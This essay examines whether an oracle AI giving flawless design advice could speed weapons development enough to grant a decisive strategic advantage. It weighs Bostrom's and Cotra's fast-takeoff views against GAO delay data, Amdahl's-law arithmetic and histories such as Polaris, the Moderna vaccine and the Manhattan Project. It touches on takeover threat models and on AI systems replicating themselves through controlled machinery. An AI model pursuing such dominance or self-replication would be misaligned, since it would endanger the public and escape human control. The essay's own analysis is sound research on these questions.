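# Whether superhuman design advice would shorten weapons and technology development

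## The question, and the path from a design to a fielded weapon

In writing about advanced artificial intelligence, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, so it affects the world only through people who act on its answers. Many researchers expect AI to surpass human engineers at design. Some of them expect that a state or company with such a system could then develop new weapons and industries far faster than anyone else. That state or company might even gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination.

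Most of that writing concerns AI systems that act for themselves or soon come to control machines. The argument is harder to make for an oracle that only gives advice. That case is also easier to check against history, because engineers have always had to turn designs into hardware, and records often show how long that took.

### What an oracle can hand over

Design advice means drawings, specifications, process instructions and test plans that people must carry out themselves. For an imaginary combat helmet, the drawing gives the shape of the shell and how far each dimension may vary. A bill of materials lists every part and substance in the helmet and the amount of each. Process instructions explain how to lay the fibre in a mould and run the press. A test plan sets out how many helmets to shoot at, drop and soak, and what counts as a pass. If a shell cracks in testing, the engineers can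 send the oracle their measurements and photographs and ask for a diagnosis.

A flawless design is one that performs as specified if people build it exactly as specified. The helmet project can still go wrong if the factory departs from the specification or the army specified the wrong helmet. Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, gives a wartime example of a wrong specification. Early P-51 Mustang fighters performed poorly at altitude, pilots reported it, and engineers fitted the Merlin engine that made the aircraft a success. Lavelle argues that an AI cut off from such reports would solve the wrong problems, however well it designed.

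Claims about superhuman design also differ in how much help they assume. The weakest assumption is that the owner receives an error-free design, meaning the drawing and the bill of materials, and factory staff must work out how to press a shell without wrinkles. A more generous assumption adds full manufacturing instructions. These remove much of the guesswork, but they cannot account for every worn press or bad batch of resin, and they may not convey tacit knowledge, the skill that practitioners have but have not written down. The most generous assumption is a standing adviser that engineers consult after every test. Surprises then cause less delay because the adviser diagnoses them at once, but the engineers must still wait for the next test to finish before they have new results to ask about.

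Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed an extreme form of the standing adviser in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. Cotra imagined unskilled workers wearing head cameras and earpieces, directed by an AI. She asked whether a thousand such people, working alongside a large robot workforce, could sustain a population of AI systems. Lee agreed that people directed this way could in theory run a whole society, a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take tens of millions of them, because someone has to be physically present at each mine in Chile, telephone pole and crawl space. On his account, good advice could replace much of what workers know, but nearly as many workers would still be needed for physical tasks.

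### From requirement to trained users

Lavelle describes defence development as a cycle from battlefield observations through ideas, basic science, engineering design, testing and manufacturing to deployment. A helmet needs no new science, and its manufacturing stage can be divided into more steps.

Work begins with a requirement. Officers and doctors study head wounds and soldiers' complaints, then decide what the helmet must stop, how much it may weigh and what the army will pay. An oracle could analyse the records very quickly, but somebody has to collect them and a ministry has to approve the money. Engineers then choose the shape, fibre and padding, and calculate how the shell will behave. The oracle helps most at this design stage, which might shrink to days.

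To make a prototype, a workshop then buys fibre, cuts a temporary mould and presses a handful of shells. A laboratory tests some of them with fragments, falls, heat and damp, while soldiers wear others on exercise for several weeks. When a shell cracks, the engineers change the drawing, and the workshop and the laboratory start again. Each round of building, testing, finding a fault and redesigning is a rework cycle. A flawless design would eliminate the rounds that design faults cause. The army would still need the first round of building and testing to find out whether the helmets match the drawing and whether it can trust the design.

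The next stage is tooling, in which the manufacturer orders permanent production equipment, such as steel moulds, presses and gauges, from other firms and waits for it to arrive. In first production, newly trained workers use that equipment to make the early batches. Inspectors reject some of these helmets, and the army tests samples again because a helmet from a production line can differ from one made by hand in a skilled workshop. The time needed for volume production depends largely on the production rate. A line that makes 500 helmets a day needs 200 working days to make 100,000, regardless of who designed them. The last stage is training, when soldiers learn to fit the helmet and depots learn to repair it. This takes an afternoon for a helmet, but far longer for the pilots and mechanics of a new aircraft.

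Fielding is the delivery of a working system to trained users in a quantity they can use. A few laboratory prototypes don't count as fielded, nor does a large stock of equipment that nobody can operate. In an interview for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig made a similar point about AI itself. He thought its military effect would depend less on the technology than on how well the armed forces absorbed it.

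Lavelle argues that skilled human intelligence is now the scarcest input at every stage, and that if AI makes it plentiful, the scarce inputs will be laboratories, production lines, test ranges and networks for collecting combat data. He still thinks the tempo of military innovation could move from decades to weeks, and he urges the United States to build flexible factories and more test ranges beforehand so that it can use the designs when they come. He identifies the likely bottlenecks but gives no schedule data to measure them.

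### The argument in four premises

The case that an oracle would give its owner a large military or industrial lead rests on four premises:

1. The oracle's designs are far better than human ones.
2. Design work and design errors take up most of development time.
3. Advice can also shorten the remaining physical steps.
4. Rivals cannot copy or counter the result before it exists in useful quantity.

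Assuming that a design is flawless means accepting the premise about its quality, and how big an assumption that is depends on the product. It is modest for a helmet, because laboratories have measured fibres and resins for decades. For a weapon that relied on poorly understood physics, it would mean assuming that someone had already done the experiments.

The premises about time can be combined in a formula. Suppose a project normally takes *T* years, its steps run one after another, and advice eliminates the time spent on design and design errors. The project then takes *T* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *s*) years, where *d* is the share of the original time spent on design and design errors, and *s* is the share of the remaining time that advice can save. With invented values, a ten-year project still takes 6.3 years if *d* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.1, but 1.5 years if *d* is 0.7 and *s* is 0.5, even though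 the designs are equally flawless in both cases. The argument can also survive a small *d* if *s* is large, because an oracle that saved little design time could still matter a great deal if it showed people how to run tests side by side or set up a factory faster.

The premise about rivals concerns the owner's speed relative to theirs. A lead begins when the owner has a useful quantity of the new system and ends when a rival has an equivalent or a counter, so fast development creates no lead if rivals are equally fast. Rivals may have oracles of their own. Lavelle points to DeepSeek's R1 model, which came close to the performance of OpenAI's o1 by using a reasoning technique that OpenAI had only recently pioneered. Secrecy could help the owner. Pruet and colleagues note that science has until now needed many people and large investments, which gave other states some view of it, and they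 ask whether AI could make significant discoveries inside a data centre with little for outsiders to observe. Factories and firing ranges are harder to hide, so secrecy would probably hold best during design and weaken as production grew.

### Who holds what

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the best-known case that one project could gain a decisive lead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed this in a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would produce such a lead, especially if they surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to think AI exceptional without rapid change.

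Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's view that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology, a year or two into the process. These agents would do more than give advice. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said AI would probably outperform every human expert at remote computer work in the early 2030s. Such systems could use human labour to build robots, and within perhaps a year or two they could control enough machinery to make more of themselves, though she stressed that she was very unsure how hard the robotics would be. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she doubted that physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities existed. This was partly because the industry faces little regulation and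 already automates its own work as fast as it can, which is true of few defence ministries.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes a more explicit calculation. Its model includes two kinds of diminishing returns: discoveries get harder as a field matures, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Under this model, achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow by a factor of roughly 600 to 1,000 over that decade. The paper raises the requirement to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten million times in the decade after AI matches human researchers, far more than required. The paper concludes that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

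On physical experiments, the paper replies that researchers could replace some with simulations, reuse old data, and use enormous amounts of AI labour to choose the most informative experiments. AI systems could also manage the people who run them. The paper adds that overall progress is an average, so rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could raise it even if medicine stood still. That is a fair reply about civilisation as a whole, but rapid progress in mathematics will not give an oracle's owner a particular weapon that depends on a slow field.

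In his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticized the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism." He argues that cells take days, months or years to show the result of an experiment, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly grants that a superhuman AI would speed science up, but denies that it could skip the prototypes and the failures. His case is strong for finding out how nature works, which is what most of his examples are about, but a helmet made of familiar materials requires much less discovery.

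The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the limit comes later, when people put a technology to use. Narayanan writes in his slides that "adoption puts a speed limit on innovation", because AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing. In a passage that Pruet and colleagues quote, the two also warn that AI could slow science down if good predictions from a wrong theory kept researchers attached to it. Lee reports a small example of slow adoption. He thought sidewalk delivery robots from the company Starship were ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they had not, although the company had grown a great deal. He could identify no missing breakthrough in the hardware, and suspected that reliability, repairs and thin profits were holding the robots back.

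Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the disagreement about the pace of change persists because each side starts from a different period of history. People who expect slow change look at the last 100 to 150 years, when growth in the richest economies stayed near 2% a year even as electricity and computers arrived. People who expect fast change look at the last ten thousand years, over which growth sped up many times. Each side also has a ready explanation for the other's error. Those who expect slow change think the others are naive about obstacles, while those who expect fast change think the others assume obstacles out of habit. Pruet and colleagues treat whether AI will speed up militarily significant science as an open question, and report that very few measurements of AI's effect on science exist.

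The Epoch AI essay of July 2026, which does not necessarily reflect the organisation's views, considers it plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but objects that almost nobody has estimated how hard specific technologies are to develop. Forecasts of economic growth do not fill this gap, because knowing the growth rate is little help in predicting when any one technology will arrive. The essay proposes that researchers pick a technology and define it concretely, state what the AI can do and what machinery it controls, and then estimate the time or resources required. It could give only one public example, Damon Binder's work on a minimal solar power system. Binder found that an economy rich in robot labour could double such a system on a timescale of weeks.

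The paper's answer to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence is that no such model is needed. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build something within a few years, then smarter ones could too. If the expert-level AIs probably could not, the analysis has at least identified what people should be arguing about. Assuming a flawless design helps with the oracle question in a similar way, because it sets the quality of the thinking at its maximum and leaves the physical work to estimate.

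The essay's own successes show that a correct calculation can precede a working machine by decades, which is why that estimate matters. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years ahead with communications satellites. The authors admit that they chose favourable cases, and they say that such work is better at showing a plausible route than at giving a date. Neither man had a finished design, so these gaps don't measure the delay an oracle's owner would face.

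## How much of a development schedule better design can remove

The case for a large lead assumes that design work and design errors take up most of development time. Simple arithmetic shows how much the lead depends on that share. No official record gives the share directly, but records of delayed weapons and a few unusually fast programmes give some idea of it.

### The critical path and the speed-up formula

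Suppose in the helmet project the manufacturer waits eight months for steel moulds after engineers settle the shell's shape. Meanwhile, another team spends three months designing the chin strap. An oracle that designed the strap in an afternoon would free that team for other work, but the army would get its helmets no sooner, because the manufacturer would still be waiting for the moulds. If the oracle settled the shell's shape two months earlier, the manufacturer could order the moulds that much earlier, and the project would finish two months sooner.

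The critical path is the chain of dependent steps whose total length sets the earliest finishing date. Here it includes the shell and the moulds, but not the strap. Hours of engineering work are therefore a poor measure of how much time an oracle could save, since a programme may have thousands of designers working in parallel with a slower step. The critical path can also change. If a supplier could deliver the moulds in two months, the strap would take longer than the moulds and set the finishing date.

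Let *p* be the share of the critical path that design accounts for, and *k* the number of times faster design becomes. A project that used to take *T* years now takes (1 − *p*)*T* years for everything except design, plus *pT*/*k* years for design. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speed-up, *S*:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

As *k* grows, *p*/*k* shrinks towards zero, so *S* can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. If design takes a quarter of the schedule, even instant design speeds the project up by only a third. If design takes half, the limit is a doubling, and a tenfold speed-up is possible only if design takes at least nine-tenths.

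A hypothetical 12-year programme illustrates the limit. Its engineers spend 3 years on the original design and 3 years redesigning it to fix faults. Planned building and testing take 2.5 years, tooling and first production take 2, and approvals take 1.5. The steps run one after another. The table gives the programme's total length if an oracle speeds up only the original design, and if it also speeds up the redesign.

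| Speed of design | Original design only | Original design and redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12 years | 12 years |
| 2 times faster | 10.5 years | 9 years |
| 10 times faster | 9.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 100 times faster | 9.03 years | 6.06 years |
| Instant | 9 years | 6 years |

Removing both items halves the schedule. Making design ten times faster achieves most of that gain. Going from ten to a hundred times faster saves about six and a half more months, and going from a hundred times faster to instant saves about three more weeks.

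Whether the oracle's designs are right matters much more. The 3 years of redesign are rework cycles. Suppose 1 of those years goes on diagnosis and new drawings and 2 on rebuilding and retesting. An oracle that worked instantly but made as many mistakes as human engineers would save the 3 years of original design and the 1 year of diagnosis and redrawing, leaving an 8-year programme. An oracle with flawless designs would also save the 2 years of rebuilding and retesting, leaving 6 years.

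### What the records of slow programmes contain

The 12 years in the example are close to the American average. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the average time to deliver a capability had risen to just over 12 years. The assessment covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programmes. GAO counts from the start of a programme to initial operational capability, when the first unit can use the new system in service. Fielding in large numbers usually comes later.

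That average covers the 75 major programmes among the 104, but leaves out six that have yet to set a new date, mostly because of long delays, so GAO expects it to rise. The 43 major programmes that had reached initial operational capability took an average of 132 months, or 11 years, and another 17 that had not reached it expected to take an average of 149 months. Together those two groups average about 11.4 years, so GAO presumably calculated its figure slightly differently. A major American weapon normally takes more than a decade to reach its first unit.

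GAO doesn't say how many of those years went to design, but some of its cases suggest what flawless designs might have saved. In November 2025 the US Navy cut its Constellation-class frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of design instability. GAO had earlier recommended that the Navy assess whether the designs should be complete before construction of the second frigate began. If the shipyard had received complete and correct drawings at the outset, it would have avoided much of that trouble.

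The Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers went wrong in another way. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the Army has made three attempts over eight years and produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions. Those units do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage. An oracle could have helped only if somebody had told it what soldiers would wear in combat.

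More systematic evidence comes from *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014), a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing. The report examined 115 programmes that had slipped by six months or more. Performance problems that testers discovered contributed to the delay in 87 of them, and trouble with funding, scheduling or management contributed in 72. Manufacturing, software or integration problems contributed in 61, and problems in conducting the tests, such as a missing target or an unavailable ship, contributed in 26.

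To correct the belief that testing delays programmes, DOT&E argued that the delays come from the faults that tests reveal. An earlier review, Gilmore's *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (2011), reported performance problems in 56 of 67 troubled programmes, while eight had trouble conducting the tests. Gilmore headed DOT&E at the time, so he had an interest in clearing testers of blame, but the gap is too wide for a few disputed cases to close.

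Performance problems appeared in 76% of the 115 programmes, but this does not justify setting *p* at 0.76, which would imply that a flawless designer could speed development up about fourfold. The four counts add up to 246, more than two causes per programme, so removing one cause would often leave another in place. The counts also don't measure how much time each cause took. If a programme lost a month to a redesign and five years to a funding dispute, DOT&E would add one to the counts for both performance and programmatic problems, though design advice would do nothing about the funding dispute.

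The study also measures only slippage, the time by which a programme overran its plan, and it includes only programmes that slipped. The original plan already contained years of design, building and testing. In *A Mixed-Method Analysis of Schedule and Cost Growth in Defense Acquisition Programs*, Hans, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021), engineers at Purdue and Texas A&M universities, cite GAO data that put the average delay in reaching initial operational capability at 21 months as of 2008. That is about a sixth of today's 11-year schedule. An oracle that eliminated only the overrun would speed development up by about a fifth. To come near doubling the speed, it would also have to shorten the planned design work.

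Some of the longest delays in the DOT&E study did not keep weapons from their users. The Patriot PAC-3 air defence system had the longest delay, at 15 years, but this was a delay to the formal decision to begin full-rate production. The Army kept buying missiles in two-year lots and used Patriot in Iraq in 2003. The production decision for the MQ-9 Reaper drone slipped by more than seven years, but deliveries were unaffected.

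Performance problems can also have causes other than design. The case notes in DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2018), a draft update of the study, describe six consecutive failed intercept tests by THAAD, a system that shoots down ballistic missiles. Each test failed in a different way. DOT&E attributed several failures to poor quality control, including a contaminated battery and stray debris, and at least one to a software error. The programme then stopped flight tests for five years while engineers redesigned the whole missile. A flawless design would have prevented the software error but not the battery contamination. Flight tests mostly succeeded when they resumed, but the programme then had to wait because its supplier of target missiles could not keep up.

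The Precision Guidance Kit, which adds satellite guidance to artillery shells, had both kinds of trouble. The Army planned to develop it in 18 months. In tests it reached 63% reliability against a planned 87%, and the engineers had to change the design. The new design worked, and the Army moved production to its permanent factory as planned. Kits from that factory were also unreliable, so the Army went back to kits from the original line for its next trials. Flawless advice would prevent delays like the redesign, but the trouble at the new factory arose after the engineers had a working design.

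Soldiers in operational tests could not operate and sustain the Spider munition system. Full-rate production slipped seven years while the Army improved the software and the training. Earlier tests had concentrated on technical requirements and paid little attention to whether soldiers could use the system. An oracle might have designed simpler controls from the start, so part of this delay counts as design time, but training the units also took time.

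Hans and colleagues studied when different causes of overruns arise by coding the reasons given in GAO's yearly reports on 19 programmes from 2003 to 2017. Immature technology came up often in the early years of a programme, and testing problems in the later ones. This method also counts how often a reason is mentioned, not how many months of delay it caused, and the team chose programmes with the most complete data, so the sample may not be typical. Still, one of the programmes shows why finished drawings can be a misleading sign of progress. The Airborne Laser programme had released 96% of its expected design drawings before it had shown that its critical technologies were mature.

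GAO's 2026 assessment also links slow delivery to immature technology. Since 2018 the Pentagon has had a faster route for programmes it intends to complete within five years. Of the 40 programmes that took it, 18 began with immature technologies. Many have struggled to deliver anything soldiers could use. The F-15EX fighter, which began with mature technologies, reached full-rate production within five years.

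These records are compatible with a *p* of about a half, as in the invented programme, but also with a much lower one. Testers often find faults that cause substantial delays, which supports the case for the oracle. But some of those faults come from manufacturing or badly chosen requirements rather than design, and nobody has published how many months each kind added.

### Programmes that took weeks or a few years

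Twelve years is an average for large peacetime programmes, and human designers completed several earlier programmes far more quickly. In May 1940 Britain ordered 320 of the fighter that became the P-51 Mustang, before any had flown. According to Museums Victoria, North American Aviation went from design to prototype in 102 days. Design World magazine reports that the prototype had no engine then and flew about six weeks later, on 26 October 1940. Deliveries began in late 1941, and Britain first used the aircraft in operations in July 1942.

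The aircraft took a little over two years to go from order to operations, and the 102 days spent designing and building the prototype were about an eighth of that. Engineers kept modifying the aircraft afterwards, so design probably accounted for a larger share of the schedule than the 102 days suggest. But even if an oracle had delivered perfect drawings on the day of the order, the company would still have had to build a production line and manufacture the aircraft, and the British would still have had to train their squadrons.

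The XP-80, the prototype of America's first operational jet fighter, the P-80, was also built quickly, but the fighter was slow to enter service. Waid records in *History in Two*, an official US Air Force history, that Lockheed designed and built the prototype in 143 days in 1943. It first flew on 8 January 1944. By early 1945 the only P-80s in a war zone were two pre-production models flying limited reconnaissance in Italy, and the type did not see combat until the Korean War. The digitally designed T-7A trainer has since followed a similar course.

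Correct design advice saves no time if engineers ignore it. According to the enthusiast site Coletti's Combat Aircraft, a British engineer who delivered the XP-80's engine warned Lockheed that the skin of the air intake ducts was too thin. The American engineers ignored him, and the ducts collapsed during the first full-power ground run. The collapse wrecked the engine and delayed the first flight by weeks.

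The shortest programme produced the GBU-28, a bomb that the US Air Force wanted for attacks on deep Iraqi bunkers in the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Guided Bomb Unit-28 (GBU-28)*, a page from the Federation of American Scientists, workers began making the bomb on 1 February, before the official go-ahead on 14 February. The first flight test followed on 20 February, and the first two operational bombs reached the theatre on 27 February. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 28 days for development and deployment, while Geiszler Jones (1991) counts 17 in *Superbomb got their attention*, a report in the newspaper *Stars and Stripes*. The two counts presumably start on different days.

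The GBU-28's makers could develop it so quickly because they adapted existing equipment and the Air Force needed very few bombs. The Air Force dropped only two during the war, one of which hit its exact aiming point, and modified and tested the design further after the fighting ended. Two bombs were enough for a particular bunker, but fielding most weapons requires far more.

Polaris, the US Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, is a better comparison for a modern programme because it was large and technically new. The Navy set up an office for sea-based missiles in 1955 and at first worked with the Army on a liquid-fuelled missile called Jupiter. Spaceline's *Polaris A1 Fact Sheet* dates the switch to a separate solid-fuel missile to December 1956. The submarine *George Washington* was commissioned on 30 December 1959 and made the first submerged Polaris launch on 20 July 1960,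 according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS George Washington (SSBN-598)*. *Navy Commemorates 50th Anniversary Of First SSBN Deterrent Patrol* (Early, 2010) confirms that it left on its first patrol on 15 November 1960. The patrol began just under four years after the switch to solid fuel and about five years after the Navy set up the office.

According to an account from the Naval Submarine League, the office originally had orders to put the system to sea in 1963, but the Navy moved the date up to December 1960 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The Navy therefore cut at least two years from the schedule without any sudden improvement in its engineers. Ample money helped, as it does in any crash programme that can pay for several approaches at once. It also helped to adapt an existing design. Hernandez (2026), in *The Evolution of Strategic Systems Programs Across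 70 years*, describes how the Navy lengthened an attack submarine to hold the missiles and left a purpose-built class for later. The Navy also accepted a range of 1,200 nautical miles for the first Polaris, although a 1955 government study had recommended 1,500.

People remember these four programmes because they were quick, so they don't represent wartime development in general. A 1940 fighter also had no software and far fewer parts than a modern one. Even so, they show that 12 years is not a physical minimum for an important new weapon. They also make it less likely that design accounts for most of the modern schedule, since human designers produced the drawings in every case. The programmes saved time mainly by reusing existing equipment, ordering weapons before they were proven to work, and accepting less capable versions at first.

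In the invented programme, an oracle's owner with flawless designs but peacetime habits needs 6 years, while a rival with ordinary engineers and the urgency of the Polaris programme might need 4. An owner with both advantages would be faster than either. If it waived the 1.5 years of approvals, for instance, the programme would take 10.5 years without the oracle and 4.5 with it, a speed-up of 2.3 instead of 2. Design advice therefore shortens a programme by a larger proportion when the organisation has already cut its other delays.

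### A vaccine designed in two days

The clearest historical case of near-instant design is Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. It consists of a strand of messenger RNA, genetic instructions that lead the body's cells to make a protein from the virus. Designing it largely meant choosing the sequence of that strand. Moderna stated in a March 2020 press release that the Chinese authorities shared the virus's genome on 11 January and that its researchers and US government scientists finalised the vaccine sequence on 13 January. Gigafact, a fact-checking organisation, confirmed the two-day claim.

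The company then made a first batch for clinical use by 7 February, tested it, and shipped it on 24 February. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. A medical review, *SARS-CoV-2*, dates the start of the large phase 3 trial to 27 July. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised emergency use on 18 December. *Stéphane Bancel*, a company history by Moderna's law firm, Goodwin, also dates the authorisation to December.

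| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first clinical batch | 13 January to 7 February | 25 |
| Testing and shipping the batch | 7 to 24 February | 17 |
| Preparing for the first volunteer | 24 February to 16 March | 21 |
| Early trials, until phase 3 began | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Phase 3 trial and authorisation | 27 July to 18 December | 144 |

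Design took two days out of 342, so *p* is about 0.006. An oracle that had produced the same sequence the moment the genome appeared would have brought authorisation forward by two days. More than 80% of the time went on trials in people. The review *Potential of Immune-Related Therapy in COVID-19* describes the plan for phase 3, in which 30,000 healthy adults at 89 sites would receive either the vaccine or a placebo, with a second injection 28 days after the first. The researchers then had to wait until enough volunteers caught the disease to compare the two groups. More volunteers or a faster-spreading epidemic would have shortened the wait, but a better vaccine design would have made little difference.

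The two days leave out years of preparation. A timeline from Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna, shows that by 2019 Moderna had published early human trial results for messenger RNA vaccines against two strains of influenza with pandemic potential. It also had encouraging results for one against cytomegalovirus, a common virus. By January 2020 the researchers could reuse much of the earlier vaccine design and change the part specific to the new virus. Design and discovery would take up a far larger share of the schedule if it were counted from the beginning of messenger RNA research. An oracle might have shortened that earlier work considerably, and the dates from 2020 cannot rule that out.

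The vaccine that the regulator authorised in December had the same sequence that researchers had finalised in January. The trials helped settle the dose but did not lead to a redesign. They mainly showed that the vaccine was safe and worked. In hindsight, a government that fully trusted the design could have started vaccinating people in the spring, as fast as factories could supply doses.

An oracle's owner would face the same choice with every design. A flawless design would shorten the planned tests only if the owner had good reason to believe it was flawless, and at first the owner could get that only by testing the oracle's earlier designs. The amount of proof people demand also depends on what they stand to lose. Regulators demand a great deal before millions of healthy people receive an injection. The US Air Force at war demanded much less, and used the GBU-28 in combat a week after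 its first test flight.

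## Dead ends and technical uncertainty in crash programmes

The speed-up formula assumes that engineers know what kind of machine to design. In a technically new programme they may not, and they can spend years on a dead end, an approach they later abandon because it cannot meet the need. An oracle that always picked the right approach would eliminate dead ends. The time saved would depend on whether the programme would otherwise have tried its options one at a time or all at once.

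### Four ways of making a fibre

Suppose the combat helmet needs a fibre that nobody has made before, and chemists propose four ways of making it. Exactly one will work, nobody can tell which, and each takes 18 months to try. If the army funds them one after another, it is equally likely to have its fibre after 18, 36, 54 or 72 months. On average, it waits 45 months and pays for two and a half attempts. If it funds all four at once, it has the fibre in 18 months but pays for four attempts. With perfect advice, it also waits 18 months but pays for only one attempt.

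| How the army proceeds | Expected time | Expected number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One approach after another | 45 months | 2.5 |
| All four at once | 18 months | 4 |
| Perfect advice | 18 months | 1 |

Perfect advice saves 27 months for an army that would have tried the approaches one at a time, but an army that would have funded them all at once saves three-quarters of its money and no time. This difference in time saved grows with the number of approaches, because trying *n* equally promising approaches in turn takes *t*(*n* + 1)/2 months on average if each takes *t* months.

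In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), the economist Richard Nelson analysed when such parallel work is worthwhile. He wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force. He recommended parallel work most clearly where the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, could not tell which option was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

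In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), the economist F. M. Scherer works through an example that Nelson published in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which takes another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds three prototypes at once, the chance that all three are poor is about 22% (0.6³). It spends $30 million on the prototypes and expects to spend about $61 million finishing one of them.

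| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Five at once | $104 million | 42 months |
| Up to three in turn | $80 million | 66 months |
| Perfect advice | $60 million | 40 months |

Building a second prototype alongside the first makes the programme faster and cheaper, because it lowers the risk of finishing a poor design. If the Air Force would pay $1 million to avoid a month's delay, as Nelson assumed, three prototypes are the best choice. Scherer objected that this analysis left out the option of building one prototype at a time and starting another if the first is poor. He calculated that trying up to three designs this way would be cheaper than any parallel strategy, but slower.

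The perfect-advice row is based on the same figures, but assumes that an adviser identifies a good design before anyone builds a prototype. Compared with building three prototypes at once, this saves a third of the money but only about six months. Compared with building up to three in turn, it saves almost 26 months. The adviser still saves six months in the first case because all three prototypes can be poor, whereas one of the four ways of making the fibre is certain to work.

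Scherer also found that the more valuable each year of having the finished product is, the more approaches are worth funding at once. A government that badly wants a weapon early, and can afford parallel work, therefore has good reason to get most of this time saving that way, without an oracle. Parallel work becomes impractical when every option is unlikely to succeed. In another of his examples, each project has a 5% chance of success, and a manager who wants a 95% chance of at least one success must plan for 60 projects. That is feasible for cheap experiments, such as the 1,600 materials Thomas Edison reportedly tested for his lamp filament, but no government could build 60 different factories to see which one worked.

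The savings also depend on how much the army trusts the oracle. If it thinks the oracle has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong about the fibre, it may still fund a second approach as insurance and lose part of the saving.

### The Manhattan Project's routes and costs

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, funded competing approaches on an industrial scale. The United States needed either enriched uranium or plutonium, and nobody had made useful quantities of either. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official US Department of Energy history (Gosling 2010), a committee compared four production methods in May 1942: gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation for enriching uranium, and reactors for making plutonium. The committee could not identify a front-runner, so it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. Scherer, who counts five methods,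 writes that planners expected each to cost about $100 million and that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the project from September 1942, told scientists that a wrong decision was better than none and that time was worth more than money. In November the project cancelled the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing in trial runs. Leaders decided to build full-scale plants for the other three methods without the usual pilot plants.

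In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) estimates that the United States spent $1.83 billion on the bomb through August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 money. Gosling puts the total at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. The shares below are Ord's and come from cost records that run to December 1945.

| Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, mainly uranium enrichment | 60% |
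| Hanford, plutonium production | 20% |
| Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Materials, aircraft, overhead and other costs | 12% |

The production sites cost 20 times as much as the weapons laboratory. About two-thirds of the total went to building facilities and one-third to operating them.

Ord estimates that the Manhattan Project's uranium route cost about three times as much as its plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. With perfect advice in 1942 that a plutonium bomb would work, planners could have skipped uranium enrichment and saved more than half the budget.

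That saving would have mattered little to the United States, which spent as much on the war every nine days as on the whole project. It could have mattered far more to a country that had to choose one route. Germany ruled out graphite for its reactors after a faulty measurement and never discovered the mistake. Its scientists then depended on heavy water, which was scarce and which the Allies repeatedly destroyed. Britain made the same error, but the Americans corrected it.

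Ord notes that elite scientists were also scarce whatever the budget, partly because radar and other wartime projects needed them too. Extra money could not quickly produce more physicists, and each additional route divided the existing ones further. An oracle would have helped even a well-funded programme by letting the same people concentrate on fewer problems.

### Which months advice could have saved

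The first atomic bomb came about six and a half years after the discovery of fission. Ord divides this period into half a year without serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three years of major commitment. Before the major commitment, the government spent only $15 million. If an oracle had told the President in 1939 that a bomb was feasible, and roughly what it would cost, the main effort might have started as much as three years earlier.

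That is a generous upper limit, because scientists did not isolate plutonium until early 1941, and an oracle in 1939 would have needed to know the results of experiments that nobody had done. The government would also have had to believe the oracle. In 1941 a British committee sent Washington the MAUD report, which contained specific plans and estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years. According to Ord, the head of the American uranium committee filed the report away without showing it to his scientists, and a physicist from the British programme had to fly over to find out why nobody had replied. In Gosling's account, two higher-ranking officials received a draft that July and acted on it immediately. Even so, the President did not approve full-scale plants until December 1942.

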